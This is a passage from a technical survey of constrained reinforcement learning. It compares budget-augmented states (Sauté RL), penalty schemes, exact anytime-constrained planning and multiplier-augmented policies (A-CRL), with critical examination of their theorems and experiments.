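This method can be implemented as a wrapper, a short piece of code between the environment and the learning algorithm. The wrapper resets the budget at the start of each run. After each action, it subtracts the cost from the budget, appends the new budget to the observation and changes the reward if necessary. The learning algorithm needs no changes because it receives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Sootla and colleagues divide the budget variable by $d$ so that it starts at 1. They used the wrapper with PPO, TRPO, SAC (which reuses old data) and two methods that learn a model of the environment.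 Since the budget is only a starting value, a user can change it after training.

### What the three theorems guarantee

The first theorem shows that, in problems without randomness, the constrained problem, its Lagrangian form with an unlimited multiplier, and the penalised problem with $n=\infty$ all have the same optimal policies. This equivalence is useful only if some policy stays within the budget. Otherwise every policy scores minus infinity, whether it exceeds the budget by a little or a lot.

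The second theorem allows random transitions and makes three assumptions:

- The modified reward is bounded, and where it jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump.
- The set of actions is compact.
- The distribution of the next state and budget changes continuously with the current state, budget and action.

For any finite $n$, the Bellman equation then holds and some optimal policy depends only on $(s,z)$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge to the optimal value for an infinite penalty.

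Sootla and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but two of them exclude more cases than that word suggests. The first requires that $-n$ be no higher than the lowest ordinary reward. This is reasonable, since the agent could otherwise earn more reward by breaking the budget. The third requires the cost to vary continuously, because the next budget depends on it. The cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the hazard zone, so the theorem does not cover the navigation robot or some of the tasks in the paper's experiments. It does cover the pendulum tasks, where the cost falls gradually to zero, and models with finitely many states and actions.

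The third theorem states that if the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. This holds because a finite value means that violations have probability zero, and every policy that never breaks the limit has the same return in both problems.

The infinite penalty is essential to this result, but an agent can't be trained with one. According to the paper's appendix, the Bellman equation also need not hold in the limit. Even if the values converge, the policies may never meet the constraint. Suppose an agent can choose any probability $p$ of breaking the budget, which earns it an extra reward of $\sqrt p$, and each violation costs $N$. Its score is $\sqrt p-Np$, which is highest at $p=1/(4N^2)$. With $N=100$, the best policy breaks the budget once in 40,000 runs on average. As $N$ grows, the best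 score converges to zero, its value under the almost-sure constraint, but for every finite $N$ the best policy still sometimes breaks the budget.

### How large the penalty must be

With finitely many states, actions and steps, some finite penalty is large enough to enforce the limit, but rarer violations require larger penalties. Suppose a shortcut adds 5 to the return and breaks the limit once in 1,000 runs. If the total penalty for a violation is $N$, the shortcut loses $N/1000$ on average, so the penalty outweighs the gain only when $N$ exceeds 5,000. If the shortcut breaks the limit once in a million runs, $N$ must exceed 5 million.

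In Sauté RL, the agent receives a penalty of $n$ at every step after the violation. If 50 steps remain, $n=100$ gives a total penalty of 5,000, ignoring discounting and the reward the agent forgoes. The same $n$ penalizes a violation near the end of the run far less, because fewer steps remain.

Sootla and colleagues tested six penalties on a double pendulum with a budget of 40 and ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 per step. At $n=0$, a run that breaks the limit earns no further reward.

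| Penalty $n$ per step | Mean return | Mean cost | 95th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.87 | 37.56 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 38.38 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 37.71 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 38.15 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 38.09 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 37.92 | 39.45 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers in both cost and return. Sootla and colleagues blame numerical problems, because the same network has to estimate rewards of at most 1 and penalties thousands of times larger. A penalty large enough to rule out rare violations in theory can therefore cause violations in practice. The table shows only small differences, but it stops at the 95th percentile, and an almost-sure limit depends on the runs beyond that.

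### The original experiments

The 2022 experiments used five random seeds and tested each trained policy on 100 runs, or 25 for one of the model-based methods. In the first task, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright while spending little time near an angle of 25 degrees from the vertical, with a budget of 30. With Sauté RL, PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget on every test run. Their Lagrangian versions exceeded it on some runs, as did constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds a limit on average cost into each policy update. The two model-based methods also stayed within the budget with Sauté RL but lost some return.

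Sootla and colleagues describe these policies as safe with probability one, but 500 test runs per algorithm cannot establish this. A policy that breaks the limit an average of once in 1,000 runs has a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 runs without a violation.

In the double pendulum task, reward and cost rise together. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit on average by pursuing reward from some starting positions and avoiding cost from others. Their costs therefore varied widely between runs, although the task is deterministic. TRPO with Sauté RL had the best overall results.

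Two further tests each removed one part of the method. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like ordinary TRPO. Without the budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent earned much less and left a large part of its budget unused. It had to be careful in every run, like the robot that always takes the detour at the crossing. Removing the budget from the state made little difference on the swing-up task, where all runs start from nearly the same position and so have a similar remaining budget at any given step. A test on such a task can easily hide the benefit of state augmentation.

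The hardest tasks came from Safety Gym, a set of robot simulations. A point robot or a car had to reach a goal near a hazard zone, with a budget of 20. The table shows results that Sootla and colleagues recorded during training.

| Method | Point: return | Point: mean cost | Point: 99th percentile | Car: return | Car: mean cost | Car: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no limit | 2.89 | 16.18 | 55.08 | 2.96 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
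| TRPO, Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 55.05 | 2.91 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| TRPO, CVaR limit on the worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.93 | 33.02 | 2.72 | 1.02 | 39.00 |
| TRPO, Sauté RL | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Sauté RL nearly eliminated hazard time with a small loss of return. The paper acknowledges that some violations remained, and the car's results in the table confirm this. At most 1 per cent of the car's runs had any cost, but the mean cost over all runs was 0.22, so the runs with a cost averaged about 22 or more, and at least one exceeded the budget of 20.

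The comparison with the Lagrangian method shows how much an average limit can permit, but it does not show that the method is a poor way to meet such a limit. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at roughly the average cost of TRPO without a limit, so a method that limits the average had almost nothing to correct. They also tuned the training settings for Sauté RL on these tasks but left the other methods at their defaults.

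### Independent reruns

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reran Sauté RL with PPO and TRPO in *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. They trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table compares some of their results with those of the Lagrangian version of TRPO. Each cell gives the mean return, then the mean cost.

| Task | TRPO, Lagrangian | TRPO, Sauté RL | PPO, Sauté RL |
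|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 3,042 / 19.5 | 2,508 / 8.0 | 2,979 / 16.8 |
| Running robot, speed limit | 2,885 / 9.0 | 2,522 / 7.6 | 2,901 / 16.2 |
| Point robot, goals | 18.5 / 23.0 | 1.0 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 7.8 |
| Car, goals | 27.0 / 26.8 | 1.9 / 4.9 | −0.7 / 22.9 |
| Point robot, buttons | 6.9 / 31.2 | −3.1 / 9.0 | −1.5 / 22.6 |

On the speed-limit tasks, Sauté RL kept the average cost well below the limit and still earned a good return. On the navigation tasks, it earned almost no return, and its average cost sometimes exceeded the limit. On a task where a car had to press buttons, PPO with Sauté RL had a mean return of −1.7 and a mean cost of 51.9, about twice the limit of 25. On a harder version of that task, TRPO with Sauté RL had a mean cost of 74.6. Some runs must have broken the limit for the mean cost to be above 25, and some could break it even if the mean were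 below 25.

The tasks differ from the original ones, in which Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazards in place because random placement could create tasks with no safe solution. The standard tasks usually place hazards at random. Sootla and colleagues also warn that their method is harder to use when rewards at each step are close to zero, as is typical in Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters. Their results support Sauté RL for speed limits, but it is likely to need considerable tuning on cluttered navigation tasks.

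### Penalising only the runs that break the limit

A penalty need not cancel the ordinary reward or be the same at every step. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), keep the reward and choose the penalty to suit the type of limit. Their state includes the cost so far, which carries the same information as the remaining budget. In the basic version, a run with total cost $C$ scores

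$$\begin{cases}R&\text{if }C\le d,\\R-\lambda C&\text{if }C>d,\end{cases}$$

where $R$ is its return. At the step that crosses the budget, the agent pays $\lambda$ times everything spent so far, and it then pays for each further cost as it arises. The Lagrangian method, by contrast, charges for cost in every run.

An earlier version of the paper, *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), contains the proofs linking four penalties to the main types of limit.

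| Penalty on a run with $C>d$ | Type of limit | Guarantee for the best penalised policy |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda C$ | Expected cost or chance constraint | Meets the limit if $\lambda$ is large enough |
| A fixed amount | Chance constraint (VaR) | Optimal for some $\alpha$, which depends on the penalty |
| $\lambda(C-d)$ | Expected excess over $d$ | Optimal for some allowed excess, which depends on $\lambda$ |
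| Infinite | Almost-sure constraint | Optimal if some policy meets the limit |

One inequality gives most of these results. Let $R^*$ be the best return without a limit and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the best return of a policy that never breaks it. The best penalised policy scores at least $R_{\text{safe}}$, and its return before penalties is at most $R^*$. Its average penalty is therefore at most $R^*-R_{\text{safe}}$. Since every violating run pays more than $\lambda d$,

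$$\Pr(C>d)\le\frac{R^*-R_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda d}.$$

At the fork, $R^*=10$, $R_{\text{safe}}=4$ and $d=25$, so $\lambda=24$ guarantees a violation probability of at most 1 per cent. A finite penalty is therefore enough to guarantee a chance constraint, but guaranteeing the almost-sure constraint for every problem requires an infinite penalty.

For expected cost, the theorem requires

$$\lambda\ge\frac{R^*-R_{\text{safe}}}{d-m},$$

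where $m$ is the largest average cost that any policy can collect from runs within the budget, counting the other runs as zero. At the fork $m=0$ and the bound is 0.24. The robot then always takes the detour and earns 4, although a coin toss would meet the same average limit and earn 7. If some policy spends exactly $d$ in every run, $m=d$ and the theorem gives no finite value at all.

A limit on the expected excess $\mathbb E[(C-d)_+]$ is related to a CVaR constraint but not the same, although Jiang and colleagues call it one. If the expected excess is at most $\beta$, the CVaR formula with $\eta=d$ gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d+\beta/\alpha$. The robot whose runs cost 0, 20 or 100 has an expected excess of 1.5 over a budget of 25, so this bound is 55 at $\alpha=0.05$, close to its true CVaR of 52. Limiting the expected excess therefore also limits CVaR, but the best policy under one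 limit may not be the best under the other.

Jiang and colleagues argue that their method reaches safe policies with a smaller $\lambda$ than the Lagrangian method. In their example, two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the budget is 4. The agent must take each path with probability at least 0.1. The Lagrangian method prefers the third path once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5, and the new method does so once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Both methods then reach the same policy, with a return of 4 and an average cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). If the agent took one of the two higher-cost paths half the time, it would earn 5.5 on average and still meet the limit on average cost.

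Sauté RL also earns a return of only 3 in the example, which the paper treats as a sign of excessive caution. But Jiang and colleagues remove the minimum probability of 0.1 only for Sauté RL. Without this minimum, the other two methods also converge to the third path and earn 3.

The advantage in $\lambda$ also does not hold in general. Suppose the budget is 25 and there are two options. The first always earns 10, but costs 20 in 90% of runs and 30 in the other 10%. The second earns 8 at no cost. With $\lambda=0.15$, the new method scores the first option at 9.55 and chooses it, so it exceeds the budget in 10% of runs. The Lagrangian method scores the first option at 6.85 and chooses the second.

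The new algorithms, Safe DQN and Safe SAC, add these penalties to standard DQN and SAC. Safe SAC also chooses only actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is within the budget. During training, both algorithms lower $\lambda$ by 5 per cent when every recent run has stayed within budget, down to a fixed minimum. They never raise it, although the theorems guarantee safety only when $\lambda$ is large enough. According to the earlier version of the paper, the starting value and minimum may need tuning for each task.

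Jiang and colleagues averaged five training runs per experiment:

- **Grid with pits.** The agent had to reach a goal at an average cost of at most 2, and each pit cost between 1 and 1.5. Both new algorithms met the limit after 1,000 episodes. Of two earlier methods that turn the average limit into limits on single decisions, one earned more but exceeded the limit more than twofold, and the other learned slowly and also exceeded it.
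- **Safety Gym.** With a limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the highest return among the methods that met the limit for both the point robot and the car. CPO earned about as much but broke the limit.
- **Larger state spaces.** Safe DQN never completed a task in which a car merges into traffic, and it never reached the goal in a task with a puddle. For the merging task, Jiang and colleagues blame the size of the augmented state space.

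On the grid, the agent needed both the augmented state and the penalty to do well. In a highway driving task, the agent learned a safe but overcautious policy with only the augmented state and the action restriction. Adding the penalty corrected the overcaution.

Safe SAC also did about as well as, or slightly better than, WCSAC, an algorithm designed for CVaR limits. This is little evidence about tail risk, because the reported tests set WCSAC to consider the average over the worst 90 per cent of runs, which is close to the average over all runs. The experiments omit Sauté RL and the plain Lagrangian method, so they do not test the paper's main theoretical comparison.

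### Why exact solutions can be expensive

A penalty is unnecessary if the possible costs of each action are known, because the agent can rule out unsafe actions. McMahan and Zhu study this approach in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for models with finitely many states, actions and steps. Their constraint requires the running total cost to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the limit that Sauté RL targets. Their version also allows negative costs, such as refuelling. A limit on the final total would not be enough in that case, because a car that runs out of fuel halfway cannot reach a later filling station.

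Their method first works forwards from the start and lists the pairs of state and total cost that the agent can reach. It keeps an action only if each of its possible costs fits in the remaining budget. Any pair with no permitted action is a dead end and receives a value of minus infinity. The method then works backwards from the last step to find the best action for every pair, which steers the agent away from dead ends. If the starting state has a value of minus infinity, no policy can meet the limit and the method reports this, whereas Sauté RL would still return a policy.

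McMahan and Zhu prove that the resulting policy is optimal and does not need to randomise. Any action that a safe policy sometimes takes must itself be safe, so the agent can always take the best one. For finite models, their proof also covers the infinite-penalty case that Sauté RL leaves open.

The running time grows with the number of different total costs the agent can reach. If the costs at successive steps are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent can accept or avoid each one, the number of totals doubles at every step. In a test with randomly chosen costs, 15 steps already took about a minute.

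No known method avoids this growth in every case, because the problem includes the knapsack problem as a special case, and the knapsack problem is NP-hard. It asks for the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, given each item's value and weight. In the reinforcement learning version, the agent considers one item per step and either takes it, for a reward equal to its value and a cost equal to its weight, or leaves it. The budget is the bag's capacity, so the best policy packs the bag optimally. This problem has only one state, two actions and no randomness. The difficulty comes from costs with many digits. When costs are whole numbers and the budget is 25, there are only 26 totals to consider, so the exact method is practical.

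Enforcing several limits at once is much harder. Even with only two, finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this with a problem in which the agent must add each number in a list to one of two costs, and each cost has a budget of half the list's total. A policy within both budgets exists only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is a well-known NP-hard problem. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a policy that meets all the limits and comes reasonably close to the best return.

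McMahan and Zhu therefore allow runs to exceed the budget $d$ by a small amount $\epsilon$. They round each cost down to a multiple of a spacing $\ell$, so after $H$ steps the recorded total is at most $H\ell$ too low. A spacing of $\epsilon/H$ keeps the total cost of every run within $d+\epsilon$, and the return is at least as high as the best return under the exact limit. With 100 steps, non-negative costs, a budget of 25 and an allowed excess of 2.5, the spacing is 0.025 and the grid has about 1,000 levels. Tracking two such budgets requires about a million combinations of levels, and tracking three requires about a billion.

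Someone who cannot accept any excess can run the same method with a budget of $d-\epsilon$. All runs then stay within $d$, but the return may be much lower, because the best return can drop suddenly as the budget shrinks. For example, a budget of 24.9 rules out a shortcut with a cost of exactly 25.

In tests on random knapsack problems with up to 50 steps and $\epsilon$ set to 10 per cent of the budget, the two versions earned similar returns even in the worst of ten trials. The strict version's return was therefore close to the best possible. With 100 steps, the approximate method took about two seconds. These problems have a single state, so the computation times show how well the method handles long runs but not large state spaces.

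Neural networks avoid the grid by taking the budget as a continuous input, but they lose these guarantees. Jiang and colleagues extend their theorems to several limits by adding one total and one penalty weight for each. Sootla and colleagues do not treat several limits, but they note that each one adds a dimension to the state, which may increase the amount of training data needed, and that the Lagrangian approach can be more efficient. They suggest using the known budget update to reduce the extra data, much as the Q-learning method for CVaR does when it updates every threshold from a single transition.

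## Meeting average requirements by making the multipliers part of the state

At the fork, the multiplier never settled, and the robot kept alternating between the short way and the detour. Neither policy solves the constrained problem on its own, but the sequence of runs does, because its average return of 7 is the highest the limit allows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this behaviour in augmented constrained reinforcement learning (A-CRL), a method for tasks that continue indefinitely and have requirements on long-run averages. The policy receives the current multipliers as part of its state, and the multipliers keep changing for as long as the trained policy runs.

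### A problem that no fixed prices solve

The main example is a monitoring problem in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites at the next step, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. In terms of costs, it may spend at most two thirds of its time away from each site.

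Under the requirements, the agent can spend at most a third of its time at the base. If it always chooses between its two available actions by a coin toss, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, so this policy is optimal.

With a multiplier for each site, the combined reward per step is

$$r_\lambda=\mathbf 1\{\text{base}\}+\lambda_1\big(\mathbf 1\{\text{site 1}\}-\tfrac13\big)+\lambda_2\big(\mathbf 1\{\text{site 2}\}-\tfrac13\big).$$

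An ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the long-run average of this reward for any fixed multipliers, but no fixed choice of them leads it to the right policy.

| Multipliers | What earns most | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Alternating between the base and the site with the higher multiplier | The sites together get half the time instead of two thirds |
| Different, with the higher one at least 1 | Staying at the site with the higher multiplier | The agent never visits the other site |
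| Equal and above 1 | Staying at either site | The agent spends no time at the base |
| Both exactly 1 | Any policy | Nothing singles out the right policy |

This is compatible with strong duality, which concerns values. At multipliers of (1, 1) the agent earns 1 per step everywhere, so every policy scores 1/3 after subtracting the constant 2/3. This equals the largest share of time the agent can spend at the base while meeting the requirements. If both multipliers equal $\lambda$, the dual problem's upper bound is $1/2-\lambda/6$ for $\lambda \le 1$ and $\lambda/3$ for larger $\lambda$, so it is lowest at $\lambda=1$. The correct multipliers therefore give the correct value, but an agent that stays at site 1 forever also scores 1/3 with them.

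Every optimal policy of a constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the correct multipliers, but other policies may maximise it too. If only a randomised policy can solve the constrained problem, at least one deterministic policy must also maximise the Lagrangian at those multipliers, because the problem with fixed multipliers is an ordinary MDP. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore expect such ties to be widespread. When only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, that policy solves the constrained problem, and the agent does not need the multipliers in its state.

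The coin-toss policy needs no memory, and for a small, known model a linear program would find it directly. A-CRL is meant for agents that must learn from experience, using algorithms that maximise a single reward.

### Learning for every price, then letting the prices move

During training, the algorithm draws a state and a set of multipliers, and the agent learns to maximise $r_\lambda$ for those multipliers. The multipliers are extra inputs to the network, so one network learns the best response to every combination of them. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this. Training does not simulate how the multipliers will change later.

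During execution the network is frozen. The multipliers start at zero, and time is divided into epochs of $T_0$ steps. After each epoch, the agent compares the average $\bar r_i$ it achieved on requirement $i$ with the required level $c_i$ and updates

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(c_i-\bar r_i)\big).$$

If the agent has neglected a site, the multiplier for that site rises until the policy sends the agent there. As long as no multiplier hits zero, $\lambda_i$ is the accumulated shortfall times the step size, so it acts as a memory. The floor at zero limits how much the agent can offset later shortfalls by exceeding a requirement early.

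In the monitoring problem with $\eta=0.5$, the multipliers settle into a six-epoch cycle if we ignore the steps spent changing sites. The table assumes that the agent alternates between a site and the base when staying at the site would earn the same.

| Epoch | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Behaviour | Base | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.08 | Stay at site 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
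| 2 | 1.08 | 0.75 | Stay at site 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Alternate between base and site 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Alternate between base and site 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Alternate between base and site 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Alternate between base and site 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Over six epochs, the agent spends two epochs' worth of time in each place, so it achieves the optimal shares even though it follows a bad policy in every epoch.

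Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this problem for 1,000 epochs of ten steps with the same step size. In their plot of the last 20 epochs, the probability of staying at site 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at epoch 989, just as the site's multiplier rises above 1. The share of time at site 1 averaged one third over all epochs, although it was not one third in any single epoch.

### What the theorem promises

The guarantee for A-CRL has two parts. Let $r_0$ be the main reward, $P^*$ the best long-run average reward under the requirements, and $B$ a bound on $|r_i-c_i|$. With probability one, the long-run average of $r_i$ is at least $c_i$ for every requirement $i$. The expected long-run average of $r_0$ is at least $P^*-\eta B^2/2$. The theorem assumes that

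- the Slater condition holds,
- the quantities $r_i-c_i$ are bounded, and
- the average over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average under that epoch's policy.

It also assumes that the agent follows a policy that is exactly optimal for the current multipliers.

The first part follows from the update rule. Raising a negative multiplier to zero can only increase it, so after $K$ epochs the average shortfall on requirement $i$ is at most $\lambda_i/(\eta K)$. The Slater condition keeps the multipliers bounded, so $\lambda_i/(\eta K)$ shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. In the monitoring problem the multipliers never exceed 1.08, so after 1,000 epochs the agent is at most 0.2 percentage points short at either site.

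The second part needs a small correction because the proof bounds the sum of the squared surpluses and shortfalls on all requirements by $B^2$, which is too low when there are several requirements. In the monitoring problem $B=2/3$, so $B^2=4/9$, but an epoch spent at site 1 has a surplus of 2/3 there and a shortfall of 1/3 at site 2, and their squares sum to 5/9. With $m$ requirements, the error term should be $m\eta B^2/2$. *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2022) includes the factor $m$ in a later version of the theorem, and adds a term for a trained network that only approximates the best policies. The corrected bound is loose in the monitoring problem, since with $\eta=0.5$ it guarantees only 11 per cent of the time at the base, while the cycle achieves 33 per cent.

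The assumption about epochs is the least realistic, because an agent that has just changed its policy may first have to travel. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a second version of the theorem for epochs long enough to make the bias small, but it requires an extra condition on how steeply the dual function rises away from its minimum.

"With probability one" refers here to the average over an infinite run, so the theorem does not guarantee that a single short run meets the requirements. With multipliers that start at zero, $\eta=0.5$ and ten-step epochs, neither multiplier reaches 1 for about 20 epochs. Until then the agent spends only a quarter of its time at each site, so a 200-step patrol misses both requirements. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the error term tenfold but extend this initial period to about 2,000 steps.

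### Four regions and a comparison with ordinary training

In a larger test, an agent moved around a ten-by-ten square and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, respectively. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained it for a million iterations with a simple policy-gradient algorithm. When they set one region's multiplier to 5 and the others to zero, the agent moved to that region. When two multipliers were high, the agent went to either of those two regions.

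They then ran the trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step with $\eta=0.01$. All 100 runs met all four requirements, and the average time in each region was well above the required share. The method worked even though one-step epochs clearly violate its theorem's assumption of unbiased estimates. The test was otherwise easy, because the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and there was no other reward to earn. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method is near-optimal.

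Primal-dual training also produces a sequence of policies that meets the requirements on average, but the agent must learn again each time a multiplier changes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used primal-dual training on the monitoring problem for 400,000 ten-step runs. The multiplier for site 1 rose above 1 after about 382,000 runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier and the accumulated shortfall kept growing in the meantime. An A-CRL agent has already learned the best response to the new multiplier, so it switches at once.

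The multiplier's step size was 200 times smaller in the primal-dual test, so the length of the delay is not a fair measure of the difference between the methods. Regardless of that length, someone who stops primal-dual training and keeps the last policy may get one that stays at a single site forever. Continuing to train during operation would avoid this, but the agent would then have to estimate policy gradients while performing its task.

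### Averaging the policies instead

Another way to get a single usable policy is to average the policies from all epochs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that drawing actions from this average gives the same long-run behaviour as A-CRL, but that depends on how one takes the average. In the six-epoch cycle, the policy at site 1 is to stay during one epoch and leave during the other five, so a plain average stays with probability 1/6. An agent that follows this average at both sites spends 45 per cent of its time at the base and 27 per cent at each site, which violates both requirements.

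The average at each state has to give more weight to policies under which the agent was often in that state. The agent spends half of its time at site 1 in the epoch when it stays and half in the epochs when it leaves, so the weighted average stays with probability 1/2, which is the optimal policy. The same rule turned an arbitrary policy into a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure.

Averaging is harder with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging two networks' parameters does not average their policies, and that storing every past network is impractical. A network trained with A-CRL reduces the storage needed, because one can keep a list of past multipliers instead of the networks themselves and draw one at random for each long stretch of operation. But the agent would then no longer correct its own shortfalls, so an error in the list or a change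 in the environment could go unnoticed.

### When to use a multiplier and when to use a budget

Sootla and colleagues argue that putting the multiplier in the state is unnecessarily complicated, because the agent can track its accumulated cost directly. They add that a multiplier is not an intuitive measure of risk during a run. They are right that the two variables carry similar information, since an unclipped multiplier is the accumulated shortfall in different units.

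The multiplier also defines the reward. For each fixed multiplier, the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem, so it can learn its response to each multiplier before anyone has chosen the requirements. The levels $c_i$ only shift the training reward by a constant, so a user can change them after training.

The multiplier and the remaining budget also enforce different limits. Sootla and colleagues compare A-CRL's guarantee with their own because both hold with probability one, but Sauté RL limits the total cost of each run, while A-CRL limits the long-run average. If the robot may spend at most 25 units of time in the hazard zone on each trip, the remaining budget is the right variable, because a multiplier reacts only after the robot has exceeded the limit, which is too late for that trip. If the robot patrols indefinitely and may spend up to a quarter of its time in the zone, there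 is no total budget to start from, and the multiplier is the better choice. A fleet operator with a limit on average cost over many trips could also use a multiplier and update it between trips.

### Taking turns in wireless networks

Most of the later evidence comes from wireless communication. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues use the method to set the power of many transmitters that interfere with one another. The aim is to maximise the total data rate while giving every user a minimum average rate. Compared with existing methods in their simulations, the method slightly reduced the average rate but greatly improved the rates of the worst-off users.

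The slow start matters in this application because channel conditions soon change. Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, bound how far the average multiplier over $K$ updates is from optimal, measured by the dual function:

$$\frac{\eta S^2}{2}+\frac{\|\lambda_0-\lambda^*\|^2}{2\eta K}.$$

Here $S$ bounds the typical size of the measured constraint values, $\lambda_0$ is the starting multiplier and $\lambda^*$ is the best one. A small step size reduces the first term but increases the second. A good starting multiplier reduces the second term without increasing the first, so Uslu and colleagues train another network to predict one from the layout of the transmitters. They also prove that, under local smoothness and curvature conditions on the dual function, the multipliers are exponentially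 unlikely to move far from near-optimal values.

Uslu and colleagues also change how the training multipliers are chosen. Earlier work drew them uniformly from a fixed range, so an agent could encounter multipliers in operation that it had rarely or never seen in training. Uslu and colleagues' method regularly runs the partly trained policy with changing multipliers and trains on the multiplier values that occur.

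The main test simulated wireless networks of 100 users in steps of 10 milliseconds and updated the multipliers every five steps. Starting from the predicted multipliers roughly halved the time until the rates of the worst-off 1 and 5 per cent of users came close to the required minimum. Two neighbouring transmitters that interfered strongly took turns, each sending at high power while the other was nearly silent, and both met their minimum rates on average. Freezing the multipliers at their average or at the best single value worked less well than continuing to update them, even after a good start. The trained neural networks also worked on simulated wireless networks of up to 400 users.

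These results support the switching mechanism when there are many requirements at once, but they do not test long-term planning. A transmitter's power affects current interference but not later channel conditions, so the agent does not have to consider how its actions affect the future.

Teams of robots can use the same switching to divide up work. In *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024), agents alternate between tasks as the multipliers oscillate. Each agent acts on its local state, and the agents coordinate by passing multipliers to one another over a communication network. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) extends this work to problems with separable dynamics.

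### A separate multiplier for every state

Some recent methods make the multiplier a function of the state instead of part of it. The policy takes only the original state as input, and a second network maps that state to a multiplier. This suits safety limits that apply in every state, such as never touching an obstacle. A single multiplier would apply the same penalty everywhere, so the agent could be too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near obstacles. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is an earlier example with limits on individual states. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses such multipliers to keep a policy close to the interventions it learns from, and allows more deviation where those interventions vary more.

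Multiplier networks tend to make training unstable. When the algorithm raises the penalty next to an obstacle, the network may also raise it in safe states nearby. Once the policy avoids the obstacle, training data from there become rare and the network can forget the penalty. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, make two changes. They add a penalty on the squared violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier catches up. They also calculate the multiplier that each state should have next,

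$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(s)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big),$$

and fit the network to these targets. Here $F(s)$ is the discounted number of future violations from state $s$, which may not exceed zero, and $\rho$ is the weight of the squared penalty.

A squared penalty would also break the tie in the monitoring problem, because at multipliers of (1, 1) it favours policies with the right shares of time. But the square of a long-run average is not a sum of single-step rewards, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm cannot optimise it directly. A-CRL avoids this by keeping the reward linear and switching between policies.

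Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that every limit point of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes exact function approximation, a return that is concave in the policy and violations that are convex in it. Return and cost generally lack these properties, which is why the usual proof of strong duality works with occupancy measures. They acknowledge that this approach is difficult to extend to a limit in every state. Their proof also assumes that a finite best multiplier exists. The Slater condition would normally ensure this, but it requires a policy with $F<0$, which is impossible here because $F$ is never negative.

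Their experiments relax the limit to $F(s)\le0.1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this tolerates a violation that is certain to happen but at least 230 steps away, or an immediate one with a probability of 10 per cent. They trained agents on eight simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, with four million steps and five random seeds each. Their method had the best overall balance of return and cost, and its training curves were much steadier than those of an earlier multiplier network. Replacing the fitting step with ordinary gradient updates increased the oscillations. The area of high multipliers around an obstacle grew with the robot's speed, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake.

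## Reducing constraint violations during training

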